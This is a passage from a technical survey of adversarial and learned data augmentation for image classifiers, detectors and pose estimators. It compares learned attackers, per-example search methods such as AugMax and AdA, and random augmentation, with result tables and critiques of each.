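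If a classifier recognizes dogs mainly by their heads, hiding the head is a strong attack on almost every photograph of a dog. Per-example search has to start from scratch on every photograph, but a network that takes the image as input could learn this attack once and then find the right patch in a single pass. How well this works in practice seems to depend on how much the attacker has to predict and what information it has about the classifier's current weaknesses.

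### Hiding and rotating detected objects

Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017), in *A-Fast-RCNN*, trained two such attackers against Fast R-CNN, a detector that turns each candidate region of a photograph into a small grid of features and classifies the region from that grid. They argue that some occlusions and deformations are so rare that even a large dataset hardly contains them, so it makes more sense to generate them than to collect them. Both attackers read the grid and alter it rather than the pixels. One outputs which cells to hide, and the other outputs how far to rotate the features, so both produce transformation parameters.

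To train the occlusion attacker, the system first slides a window across each region's feature grid, blanking the features under it and recording the loss at each position. The window is a third of the grid's width. The attacker learns to predict the position with the highest loss, then trains alongside the detector. It rates every cell, and the system hides a random selection from the top-rated half. Masks that clearly lower the detector's score for the correct class become new training targets. Wang and colleagues model this step on REINFORCE because hiding a cell is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient.

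Rotating a feature grid is differentiable, so the rotation attacker can learn directly from the detector's loss. Without a limit, it would soon turn objects upside down, which is usually the hardest view, so Wang and colleagues cap the angle at 10 degrees in either direction. They also split the feature channels into four groups and have the attacker choose an angle for each group, to make trivial solutions less likely. No rotation of a real object would turn its features by four different angles at once, so this attacker provides useful training examples but doesn't find the worst case over actual rotations.

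The occlusion attacker gave these results for a detector built on AlexNet, a small network, and tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a detection benchmark with 20 kinds of everyday object.

| How the system chose what to hide | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 57.0 |
| Random cells | 57.3 |
| Worst window, searched for each region | 57.7 |
| Attacker frozen after its first stage | 57.5 |
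| Attacker trained alongside the detector | 58.5 |

The rotation attacker reached 58.1, and both attackers together reached 58.7. With the larger VGG16 network, using both attackers raised the score from 69.1 to 71.4, and on the 2012 edition of the benchmark from 66.4 to 69.0. Newer detectors passed these scores long ago, but the comparison in the table is still informative. Random hiding accounts for only 0.3 of the 1.5 points gained. The frozen attacker does slightly worse than the search it imitates because it gets no feedback as the detector changes. Training it alongside the detector adds a point.

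The trained attacker beats the per-region search, but its advantage may come from a wider choice of masks. The search tried only single square windows, while the attacker could hide scattered cells. The result would be stronger evidence for amortization if both had chosen from the same masks.

### Scale, rotation and occlusion for human poses

*Jointly Optimize Data Augmentation and Network Training* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to pose estimation, in which a network locates a person's joints in a photograph. The attacker also outputs transformation parameters, choosing a scale and a rotation for the photograph, or parts of the pose network's internal features to hide. It takes the pose network's features as input rather than the photograph, so its input for a given photograph changes as the pose network learns.

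When the attacker output a scale and an angle directly, training collapsed, again because the attacker turned people upside down. Peng and colleagues instead divided the allowed scales into seven ranges and the allowed rotations into nine. The attacker predicts a probability for each range, and the system draws a range and then a value within it. For occlusion, the attacker predicts probabilities over a 4 × 4 grid, and the system hides one or two cells. The system scales and rotates the photograph itself because the labelled joint positions have to move with it.

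The attacker first learns from an exhaustive search. The system tries all 63 combinations of scale and rotation on each training image, adds up the losses in each range, and normalizes the sums into two target distributions. These targets give harder ranges more probability without giving all of it to the hardest one. For occlusion, the first targets come from how often joints fall in each cell, without any search.

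Repeating the search throughout training would be too slow, so joint training uses a simple contest. For each image, the system draws one transformation from the attacker and one at random, and compares the pose network's losses. If the attacker's choice was harder, the probability $\pi_i$ of the range it drew goes up and the other $k-1$ probabilities go down equally:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i+\alpha\pi_i,\qquad \pi_j\leftarrow \pi_j-\frac{\alpha\pi_i}{k-1}\quad (j\neq i).$$

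Suppose there are nine rotation ranges, the drawn range has a probability of 20%, and $\alpha=0.1$. Winning raises that range to 22% and takes 0.25 percentage points from each of the others. Losing does the reverse. (The printed formula for losing also subtracts from the other ranges, which is presumably a misprint, since the probabilities would no longer sum to one.) The attacker then trains toward the adjusted distribution. No gradient has to pass through the transformation, but the update depends only on which of the two losses was larger, so a rotation that barely beats the random one earns the same reward as one that triples the loss.

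Peng and colleagues also restrain the attacker by splitting each batch into thirds. One third gets ordinary random augmentation, one gets the attacker's scaling and rotation, and one gets its occlusion, because an image altered in all of these ways may be too hard to learn from.

On the validation images of MPII, a dataset of people in everyday activities, a network trained with random augmentation located 87.0% of joints to within half a head's length. Adding adversarial scaling and rotation raised this to 87.5%, adding adversarial occlusion instead raised it to 87.4%, and adding both raised it to 87.8%. A second, smaller network also gained 0.8 points in total. On the MPII test set, the full system reached 91.5%, compared with 90.9% for the same type of pose network in its original paper, and on a sports dataset it reached 94.5%, up from 93.0%. These were leading results in 2018. The gains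 varied by joint. Ankle accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the validation images but fell from 83.6% to 83.5% on the MPII test set.

Peng and colleagues also plotted the pose network's loss against rotation during training. When rotations were drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, large rotations stayed much harder than small ones until the end. With the attacker, the loss curve flattened and the attacker's distribution of rotations followed its shape, so the attacker did track the pose network's weaknesses. But a bell curve rarely produces large rotations, and drawing angles evenly from the same range might also have flattened the loss curve. They tested neither that nor an attacker that ignores the person in the picture, so the gains can't be credited specifically to looking at each input.

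### Why the image alone was not enough for pixel attacks

Peng and colleagues' attacker describes its scales and rotations with only 16 probabilities, while an attacker that changes individual pixels has to output 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, one for each colour value. Most work on learned search has used pixel perturbations anyway, because gradient ascent works well on them and gives a strong baseline.

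Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, trained convolutional attackers that may change each colour value by up to about 8 of 255 brightness levels. They hoped that one network shared by all images would learn structure common to their perturbations. They compared three versions:

- The naive attacker receives the image and returns a perturbation.
- The gradient attacker receives the image together with the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to every pixel.
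- The two-step attacker applies the gradient attacker twice, with a fresh gradient after the first perturbation.

In each case the attacker trains on the classifier's loss, and the classifier trains on the attacker's images. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting CIFAR-10 classifiers on clean images and under gradient-ascent attacks of 20 and 100 steps.

| Attack used in training | Clean (%) | 20 steps (%) | 100 steps (%) | Seconds per epoch |
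|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 10 steps | 87.30 | 47.04 | – | 1,311 |
| Naive attacker | 94.53 | 0.01 | – | 294 |
| Gradient attacker | 85.84 | 51.17 | 47.72 | 618 |
| Two-step attacker | 85.35 | 54.32 | 52.12 | 805 |

Training against the naive attacker, which receives only the image and attacks in a single pass, did not make the classifier robust. The classifier was about as accurate on clean images as one with no adversarial training, and gradient ascent fooled it almost every time. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training without gradient information. The naive attacker's only information about the classifier is in its own weights, and the classifier changes with every step. The gradient gives an attacker current information about the classifier for each image. For the same reason, Jiang and colleagues expect earlier generators that receive only the image,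 such as Baluja and Fischer's, to protect only against simple attacks on easy datasets.

The result may not apply to rotations or shifts. A few parameters are much easier to predict than thousands of pixel changes, and the detection and pose attackers both receive features from the network they attack, which carry some information about its current state. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a network can learn hard cases from images alone.

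The two successful attackers lowered accuracy almost as much as 100 steps of gradient ascent. Against the classifier it had trained with, the two-step attacker lowered accuracy to 52.71%, which was more damaging than 20 steps of gradient ascent (54.32%) and slightly less damaging than 100 (52.12%). The gradient attacker fell 1.96 points short of the 100-step search. Even 100 steps may miss the true worst case, so the learned attackers may fall further short of it than these gaps show.

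The defensive gains are clearest on CIFAR-100, where Jiang and colleagues trained the baseline themselves instead of taking its accuracy from an earlier paper. Training with the two-step attacker raised accuracy under 100 steps of gradient ascent from 22.06% to 29.75%. Training with the gradient attacker took about half as long as training with ten-step gradient ascent, but almost six times as long as ordinary training, because every batch needs a pass to obtain the gradient, a single pass through the attacker, a pass on the perturbed images, and updates to both networks.

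### Learning the update rule

Xiong and Hsieh argue that convolutional attackers are also hard to train. These attackers have many weights, which makes a min-max game between two changing networks harder to optimize, and they can't follow a long sequence of search steps. Jiang and colleagues ran into part of this problem when a slimmer version of their attacker trained less reliably. Xiong and Hsieh therefore kept the step-by-step search and learned only the rule for each step.

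They first showed that the usual rule could be improved. On MNIST, they replaced the fixed step size of ten-step gradient ascent with one chosen by line search, which starts with a large step and halves it until the loss rises enough. Against a classifier from ordinary adversarial training, line search lowered accuracy from 87.33% to 86.09%. Training a classifier with line search raised its accuracy under the original attack from 87.33% to 88.71%. But line search needs many extra loss evaluations, so they trained a network to produce good steps without it.

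Their attacker is a small recurrent network that handles each pixel separately and outputs a pixel perturbation. At step $t$ it receives the loss gradient $d_t$ for one pixel and keeps ten numbers, $h_t$, as a memory of earlier gradients:

$$\delta_t=\tanh(Vh_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=\tanh(Ud_t+Wh_t).$$

The system adds $\delta_t$ to the pixel and returns the image to the allowed range. All pixels of all images share $U$, $V$ and $W$, which contain 10, 10 and 100 numbers, so the attacker has only 120 weights. The formulas have no constant terms, because a constant would keep moving the image away from a maximum after the gradient had vanished. The attacker is trained to maximize the sum of the classifier's losses after each of ten steps, with more weight on later steps, which rewards raising the loss quickly as well as reaching a high final loss.

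Xiong and Hsieh compared the recurrent attacker with L2LDA, a 2019 system that extends Jiang and colleagues' convolutional approach to repeated steps and has 500,944 weights. An epoch took 269 seconds with the recurrent attacker and 1,972 seconds with L2LDA. The next table gives each CIFAR-10 classifier's lowest accuracy across all the attacks they tried.

| Inner search used in training | VGG-16 (%) | Wide ResNet (%) |
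|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 40.75 | 45.13 |
| L2LDA | 34.27 | 44.19 |
| Recurrent attacker | 42.89 | 45.98 |

In these runs, the large generator did worse than plain gradient ascent, which supports the criticism, but the evidence is indirect because the two learned attackers differ in much more than their number of weights. Jiang and colleagues had also reported clear gains from a large convolutional attacker. Combining the recurrent attacker with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions under attack, raised the lowest accuracy of the Wide ResNet from 52.68% to 54.11%.

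The recurrent attacker lowered accuracy more than gradient ascent did in the same number of steps. Against the VGG-16 classifier from ordinary adversarial training, accuracy was 42.32% after ten steps of gradient ascent, 41.07% after ten learned steps, and 40.75% after 100 steps of gradient ascent. Running the learned rule for 40 steps lowered accuracy to 40.70%, although the rule had trained on only ten. But the method doesn't save computation in training, since it still takes ten steps on every image and roughly doubles the time per epoch compared with gradient ascent. It also departs somewhat from the original argument, because the network receives only gradients, never the image. It learns a way of climbing the loss that it can apply across images, rather than knowledge about heads or joints.

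*Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced a similar recurrent attacker for testing finished classifiers. It also outputs pixel perturbations, but trains against several defended classifiers so that it can attack new ones without retraining. Each training round holds out some of these classifiers and favours updates that also help against them. A penalty keeps each learned step close to the ordinary gradient step, because training was otherwise unstable. With a special method for choosing starting points, the attacker found more failures on all 12 defended classifiers than AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. This suggests that different classifiers share some structure, as different images do. AutoAttack nevertheless remained a common benchmark, and the next method's tests rely on it.

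### LAS-AT: choosing how hard to search

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, give the attacker a much smaller job. Their strategy network reads the image and chooses three settings for ordinary gradient ascent:

- the budget, which is the largest change allowed to any colour value, from 3 to 15 brightness levels;
- the step size, from 1 to 6 levels;
- the number of steps, from 3 to 15.

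The strategy network outputs only the settings for gradient ascent, which then produces the pixel perturbation. Like Jiang and colleagues' naive attacker, the network receives no gradients, but it needs them less because the search it controls uses them at every step.

Because the number of steps is discrete, Jia and colleagues sample one combination of settings for each image and train the network with REINFORCE. If loss were the only reward, the network could learn to always choose the largest budget, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, and a good search almost always reaches a higher loss with it. The reward therefore also measures how much the attack helps the classifier.

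To compute it, the system attacks the image $x$ with the chosen settings, which gives $x_{\text{adv}}$, and takes one ordinary training step on the result, which changes the classifier's weights from $w$ to $\hat w$. It then attacks the updated classifier with a fixed reference attack of ten steps, a step size of 2 and a budget of 8, which gives $x_{\text{ref}}$. The reward is

$$R=\ell\big(f_w(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big)-2\,\ell\big(f_{\hat w}(x_{\text{ref}}),y\big)-4\,\ell\big(f_{\hat w}(x),y\big).$$

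The first term gives a higher reward to attacks that are hard now, the second to attacks that leave the classifier better able to withstand the reference attack, and the third to attacks after which it still labels the clean image well. If a strong attack gives losses of 2.0, 1.30 and 0.60 in the three terms, and a weaker one gives 1.5, 1.20 and 0.50, their rewards are $2.0-2.6-2.4=-3.0$ and $1.5-2.4-2.0=-2.9$, so the weaker attack gets the higher reward. The reward combines the loss reward of Adversarial AutoAugment with something like Lin and colleagues' validation reward, except that it uses training images and measures the classifier only one step ahead. One step usually changes a classifier very little, so the differences in the last two terms are probably much smaller in practice than in this example.

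How often the strategy network trains makes a large difference to the time needed. With an update at every classifier step, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 1,378 minutes. With one update for every 40 classifier steps it took 365, compared with 261 for ordinary adversarial training. (The paper's text describes the ratio the other way round, but the timings only make sense in this order.)

Jia and colleagues added the strategy network to three existing forms of adversarial training, including TRADES and AWP, which perturbs the classifier's weights as well as the image. Each cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack at a test budget of 8, first after training with fixed attack settings and then after training with learned ones. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

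| Base method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.69 → 53.58 | 27.86 → 29.03 | 13.78 → 16.74 |
| TRADES | 53.40 → 54.15 | 25.94 → 28.12 | 12.32 → 14.08 |
| AWP | 53.90 → 55.52 | 28.86 → 30.77 | 17.34 → 18.42 |

Accuracy under attack rises in all nine comparisons, by between 0.75 and 2.96 points. Accuracy on clean images also rises in eight of them, which is unusual because making a classifier more robust normally lowers it. With a larger classifier, the method reached 57.61% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2022. The previous best among classifiers trained without extra real or generated images was 57.20%.

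It is less certain how much the two extra reward terms contribute. Under ten steps of gradient ascent, the ResNet-18 scored 53.15% with fixed settings, 53.88% with the loss term alone, and 54.29% with the full reward. But changing only how often the strategy network trains moved the score between 53.53% and 54.29%, with no clear pattern, so the 0.41-point gain from the extra terms could easily be chance. Under AutoAttack the extra terms added 0.83 points, which is somewhat better evidence that they help.

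Jia and colleagues also report that LAS-AT has a large lead over three methods that strengthen the attack during training by hand-written rules. Under 20 steps of gradient ascent on CIFAR-10, LAS-AT scored 55.61% and the best of the three scored 49.86%. The training recipe could explain much of this lead. Ordinary adversarial training, with fixed settings in both cases, scored 45.8% in that comparison but 55.08% elsewhere in the same paper, where it used early stopping.

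Jia and colleagues compared LAS-AT, whose attacker takes each image as input, with Adversarial AutoAugment and Lin and colleagues' method, whose attackers don't. The methods all tuned the same three settings over the same ranges, and models trained with LAS-AT were more robust under every attack tested. This is the most direct support so far for conditioning on the input, but the methods also differ in their rewards and in how often they update.

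The gain from the strategy network could also come from a gradual move to larger budgets. The network used the whole range of budgets early in training and almost only large ones by the end, while the other classifiers trained at a fixed budget of 8. A simple schedule could provide the same increase without looking at any image. A good control would shuffle the chosen settings among the images in each batch. The classifier would then train on the same mixture of attacks, and any loss of robustness would show how much the choice for each image had contributed.

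## The case for optimizing separately on every example

Per-example optimization ensures that the attack depends on the image. It also always targets the current classifier, and it isn't limited by the size or training history of another network. When a transformation has only two or three parameters, a search over a fine grid of their values can show how much the optimization missed.

There is a further argument for aiming at the worst case in the first place. Whatever distribution $q$ of transformations a classifier meets in use, its mean loss on an image can't exceed the maximum:

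$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim q}\big[L(x,p)\big]\;\le\;\max_{p\in P}L(x,p).$$

Training on random draws from a distribution $\beta$ guarantees only that $\mathbb{E}_{q}[L]\le c\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[L]$, where $c$ is the largest ratio of $q(p)$ to $\beta(p)$. Suppose a classifier trains on tilts spread evenly over the whole range and reaches a mean loss of 0.05, but a badly mounted camera always tilts within the same hundredth of that range. Then $c$ is 100, and the guarantee is only that the mean loss is at most 5.0, which is too weak to be useful. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument for its own per-example method. The argument holds only if the search finds the maximum, the set $P$ contains the transformations met in use, and labels stay correct under all of them.

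### A yardstick from rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues ran the same three searches over rotations and shifts on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, on classifiers for MNIST and ImageNet, and on classifiers trained with random rotations and shifts. The table gives the percentage of test images labelled correctly.

| Classifier | No attack | Gradient ascent | Worst of 10 draws | Grid of 775 |
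|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, random rotations and shifts | 99.53 | 98.78 | 98.33 | 95.79 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.02 | 85.92 | 79.92 | 58.92 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 65.96 | 66.05 | 50.62 | 32.90 |

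In the last row, gradient ascent leaves the classifier slightly more accurate than no attack. The ascent starts from a random transformation, and this classifier is more accurate on randomly transformed images (68.60%) than on untouched ones. An ascent that stops at a low local maximum of the loss doesn't cancel the benefit of that start. Under grid search, the same classifier fails on two thirds of the images.

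The worst transformation on the grid seems to be close to the true worst case. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* used a finer grid of 7,500 transformations in some experiments, and accuracy fell only slightly further.

A learned attacker for rotations and shifts therefore has two baselines on each classifier. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, it has to bring accuracy below 20.13% to beat ten random draws and close to 2.80% to match the grid. The classifier withstands ten draws but fails somewhere on the grid for about 17% of the test images. If 20% of all transformations fool the classifier on an image, ten draws miss them all only 11% of the time, but if 5% do, ten draws miss them 60% of the time. A trained attacker can therefore contribute most on images where few transformations fool the classifier,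 though those transformations may also be difficult to predict. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that fool an ImageNet classifier on individual images and found several separate ranges with safe angles in between.

Even a crude search helps in training. When Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random draws instead of a single one, accuracy under the grid rose from 59% to 69% on CIFAR-10 and from 33% to 53% on ImageNet. Accuracy on untouched ImageNet images also rose, from 66% to 76%. They conjecture that a more reliable search would help further. In the *Invariance-inducing* paper, however, training with more than ten draws improved results only minimally, which is some reason to doubt this.

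### AugMax: searching over mixtures

Augmentation policies use many more operations than rotations and shifts, and several of these operations have no usable gradient. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, get around this by choosing the operations at random and searching only over how to blend the results. They build on AugMix, a random method that sends each image through three parallel chains of one to three operations and then blends the three outputs with the original:

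$$g(x;m,a)=(1-m)\,x+m\sum_{i=1}^{3}a_iA_i(x).$$

Here $A_i(x)$ is the output of chain $i$, the weights $a_i$ are non-negative and add up to one, and $m$ lies between 0 and 1. AugMix draws $m$ and $a$ at random. AugMax draws the chains at random too, but solves

$$\max_{m,\,a}\;\ell\big(f_w(g(x;m,a)),\,y\big)$$

for each image. The derivative of the loss with respect to $a_i$ is $m$ times the inner product of $A_i(x)$ with the loss gradient over the pixels of the blended image. This derivative is exact even if chain $i$ contains posterizing or solarizing, because the search begins after those operations have finished.

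A softmax converts three scores into the weights, which therefore add up to one. The search starts from random values between 0 and 1, moves $m$ and each score by 0.1 per step in whichever direction raises the loss, and stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. The paper's main text gives a limit of five steps on ImageNet and ten elsewhere, while its appendix gives five throughout. The choice hardly affects accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which was 90.49% with five steps and 90.67% with ten.

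A five-step search can't reach every blend. Even from the most favourable start, it raises the weight of one chain to at most 79%. The randomly drawn chains also limit how hard the image can become. But AugMax has only three free numbers, so it would be easy to check exhaustively. In steps of 0.1, there are 66 ways to divide the weight among three chains and 11 values of $m$. That makes 726 blends, about as many as there are transformations in the rotation grid.

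The classifier trains on the original and AugMax versions of each image, with a penalty if its predictions differ across these two and an AugMix version. Wang and colleagues tested the classifiers on ImageNet-C and its counterparts for smaller datasets. ImageNet-C applies 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet test images at five severities. AugMix and AugMax leave out operations that overlap with these corruptions. Each cell gives percent accuracy on clean images, then on corrupted ones.

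| Dataset and classifier | Standard augmentation | AugMix | AugMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt-29 | 95.60 / 71.70 | 96.25 / 89.08 | 96.39 / 92.11 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-40-2 | 94.78 / 73.71 | 95.67 / 89.01 | 95.68 / 90.67 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNeXt-29 | 79.95 / 47.76 | 78.58 / 65.37 | 80.70 / 68.86 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 61.64 / 23.91 | 61.79 / 36.85 | 62.21 / 38.67 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.83 / 30.91 | 68.06 / 34.58 | 67.62 / 35.01 |

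AugMax beats AugMix on corrupted images in every reported comparison, by up to 3.49 points. On ImageNet the gain is only 0.43 points, and accuracy on clean images falls by 0.44 points. Only part of the gain comes from the search, because the AugMax classifiers also use a new normalization layer that treats clean and augmented images separately and adjusts half of the channels image by image. In a three-seed comparison on the Wide-ResNet, AugMix with its usual layers reached 89.01% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AugMix with the new layer reached 89.74%, and AugMax with the new layer reached 90.67%. The search therefore accounts for 0.93 of the 1.66 points gained on CIFAR-10, and for 1.33 of the 1.79 points gained on CIFAR-100.

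AugMax also improved robustness to rotations and shifts. A ResNeXt-29 on CIFAR-10, tested under the worst of ten random draws of these transformations, had 30.3% accuracy after standard training, 54.3% after AugMix and 63.2% after AugMax.

More searching did not always produce a better classifier. When Wang and colleagues continued the search until the third misclassified step instead of the first, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.67% to 90.21%. They also tried searching over the strengths of the operations, such as angles and distances. For each CIFAR-100 image, this variant drew five sets of strengths, kept the hardest, and blended at random. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 56.89%, compared with 62.67% for AugMix and 64.02% for AugMax, and its clean accuracy was also about six points lower. A variant that searched both strengths and blends, with a further attack that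 displaces pixels, reached only 38.65%.

A difference in testing may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Engstrom and colleagues, whose classifiers improved when they trained on the worst of ten draws. Engstrom and colleagues attacked with the same rotations and shifts they had searched in training, whereas Wang and colleagues tested on corruptions outside the searched set. Getting closer to the maximum over one set of transformations should help against that set, but it need not help against noise or fog.

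### AdA: searching the weights of a second network

Calian and colleagues' method, AdversarialAugment or AdA, needs no list of operations. It uses a corruption network $c_\phi$, an existing network that takes an image and normally returns a similar one, for example after compressing and restoring it. Small changes to this network's weights produce colour shifts, blur and other distortions. For each training image, AdA searches for the change $\delta$ that makes the output hardest for the classifier:

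$$\max_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f_w(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_i\|_2\le\nu\,\|\phi_i\|_2\ \text{ for every layer } i.$$

With $\nu=0.015$, the change to each layer can be at most 1.5% of the size of the layer's weights. Without this limit, the search could set all the weights to zero and return a blank picture.

The search starts from a random change to the second network's weights and follows the sign of the gradient, scaling back the change to any layer that exceeds the limit. It takes ten steps on CIFAR-10 and three longer steps on ImageNet. If the resulting image differs too much from the original in structural similarity, which the garlic-seedling reward also uses, AdA blends the two until the result is similar enough. The second network's weights return to their original values before the next image, so it is not a learned attacker.

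In a small space, a grid search can check how close per-example search comes to the worst case. AdA gives up this advantage because its best corruption network for CIFAR-10 has about 1.37 million weights, too many for a grid to cover. The network is EDSR, a model that normally sharpens low-resolution images. Without a grid, there is no independent check on how close AdA's ten steps come to the worst case.

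Calian and colleagues combined AdA with AugMix and with DeepAugment. DeepAugment randomly distorts the weights and internal signals of two image-to-image networks, using hand-written rules. Each arrow in the table goes from the result without AdA to the result with it. AdA uses EDSR on CIFAR-10 and four corruption networks on ImageNet, where training used smaller images. Corruption error is the average error on corrupted images, so lower is better. For ImageNet, it is relative to the errors of an older network, AlexNet.

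| Random augmentation | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, corruption error | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 91.17 → 93.37 | 29.37 → 15.47 | 74.88 → 73.20 | 82.40 → 75.03 |
| AugMix | 96.09 → 96.15 | 12.26 → 9.40 | 74.25 → 71.68 | 77.12 → 72.27 |
| DeepAugment | 92.60 → 91.17 | 11.94 → 12.37 | 72.25 → 70.61 | 73.04 → 65.54 |
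| AugMix and DeepAugment | 95.42 → 94.92 | 7.99 → 7.83 | 71.57 → 69.26 | 70.05 → 62.90 |

The last row has the lowest corruption error on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, AdA lowers corruption error by only 0.16 points, while clean accuracy falls by half a point. On ImageNet, it lowers corruption error by a substantial 7.15 points, while clean accuracy falls by 2.31 points. Used alone, AdA does worse than either random method on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it beats AugMix but not DeepAugment. Calian and colleagues list this among their method's main limitations.

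They also varied the number of search steps, which tests the search more directly. With only the random starting change and no search steps, the corruption error on CIFAR-10 was 28.35%. It fell to 17.91% with two steps and 14.91% with four, and was 15.47% with ten. They conclude that the most robust classifiers require the search. But the random changes in this test are a weak baseline. Changing more than a million weights in a random direction probably has little effect on the picture, which would explain why the error stays close to the 29.37% of training without AdA. DeepAugment's hand-written random distortions, which use EDSR and one other network, reach 11.94% without any search.

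The benefit is clearer when the test is a worst case. Calian and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 classifiers by changing pixels by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. None of the classifiers had been trained on such attacks. Accuracy was 23.21% after training with AugMix and DeepAugment, and 49.95% with AdA added.

### The cost in classifier passes

The other limitation Calian and colleagues concede is computation. Each search step takes a forward and a backward pass through the classifier and another pair through the corruption network. On CIFAR-10, a training image needs ten forward-and-backward passes through the classifier for the search and one for the training step, compared with one in ordinary training. On ImageNet it needs four. The team used fewer steps and smaller images there because the full search took too much computation. AugMix and DeepAugment need no search passes.

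AdA also needs a separate set of weight changes for every image. For EDSR, these take 5.48 megabytes per image, or about 5.6 gigabytes for a batch of 1,024 images. To save memory, AdA searches for the changes on eight CIFAR-10 images at a time, or one ImageNet image, which loses some of the speed of parallel processing.

The rotation searches take less compute per candidate because they need only a forward pass. AugMax needs up to five or ten forward-and-backward passes, but many images probably need fewer because the search stops at the model's first mistake. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, an epoch took 5,264 seconds with AugMax, 3,622 with AugMix, 2,669 with standard augmentation and 37,162 with adversarial training on pixel changes. Per-example search can thus take fairly little compute if it covers only a few parameters and doesn't have to find the maximum.

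### Keeping a distribution of viewpoints for each object

Searching over camera positions takes much more computation, because the system has to render a new picture for every candidate. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) searches for viewpoints from which a classifier fails to recognize an object. It first fits a neural radiance field to photographs of the object, producing a network that can render the object from new positions. Six numbers describe the camera, three for its rotation and three for its location. *ViewFool* fits a Gaussian distribution over these numbers, with an entropy bonus, rather than finding a single worst viewpoint.

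Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, use such distributions to train classifiers. For object $i$ with label $y_i$, let $R_i(v)$ be the picture from camera position $v$. The inner problem is

$$\max_{\pi_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_i}\big[\ell(f_w(R_i(v)),\,y_i)\big]+\lambda H(\pi_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is a mixture of 15 Gaussians, so that it can cover several separate regions of hard viewpoints. Differentiating through the renderer would take too much memory. Instead, each update draws 100 viewpoints, renders them, and shifts the distribution toward those with high losses, much as REINFORCE does.

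The system stores 195 numbers between updates to describe each object's distribution. In the first epoch it makes 50 updates per object, using 5,000 pictures for each object. In each later epoch it picks one object from each of the 100 classes and makes ten updates, starting from the stored values. With nine training objects per class, the first epoch takes 4.5 million pictures and each later one takes 100,000, so starting afresh for all objects in every epoch would take 45 times as many. However, the stored distributions can become outdated as the classifier changes, because an object waits nine epochs on average for its next update. Ruan and colleagues rely on each distribution being wide enough to remain hard for the classifier in the meantime.

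This method lies between per-example search and a learned attacker. Like a learned attacker, it reuses earlier work, but it has no network to propose viewpoints for an unfamiliar object. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and on hard viewpoints of objects held out from training.

| Viewpoints in training | Ordinary photographs | Single-Gaussian attack | Mixture attack |
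|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 85.60 | 8.28 | 8.98 |
| Random | 85.82 | 34.80 | 33.52 |
| From single Gaussians | 85.66 | 55.12 | 58.75 |
| From mixtures | 85.70 | 59.84 | 59.61 |

Training on fitted viewpoints beat training on random ones by 20 to 26 points, with almost no drop in performance on ordinary photographs. The tests used the same kinds of attack as the training, which favours the fitted viewpoints. On images that didn't come from these attacks, the advantage shrank to 7.1 points on MIRO, a collection of objects photographed from many angles, and only 1.4 on ObjectNet, which contains household objects in unusual positions.

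These accuracies under attack are all upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, because a better search might find worse viewpoints. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, adds a certification method called ViewRS. It computes a range of viewpoint changes within which the prediction provably stays the same, regardless of how well an attacker searches.

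Ruan and colleagues also found that different objects of the same class, such as four sofas, have very similar regions of hard viewpoints. Late in training, the stored distributions became less varied and the classifier began to overfit to them. The system therefore draws viewpoints from the distribution of another object in the same class half the time, which improved robustness. The similarity between objects weakens the case for searching separately on every example, because a learned attacker could exploit it.

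## The case that random variety is enough

Per-example search and learned attackers both look for the hardest allowed transformation. That may be the wrong target when the goal is accuracy on new photographs, or on photographs with everyday noise and blur. Suppose 1% of photographs are severely tilted and the rest are level. One classifier has a loss of 0.1 on level photographs and 3.0 on tilted ones, for a mean of about 0.13. Another has a loss of 0.5 on both. Worst-case training favors the second classifier because its highest loss is lower, even though its mean loss is almost four times as high.

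Some of the results on corrupted images suggest that random variety is enough. On CIFAR-10, DeepAugment's random distortions led to fewer errors than the distortions AdA searched for, and AugMax did slightly worse when it searched for longer. The strongest evidence for random augmentation, though, comes from ordinary test accuracy, where very simple rules have matched trained policies.

### Uniform sampling instead of a policy

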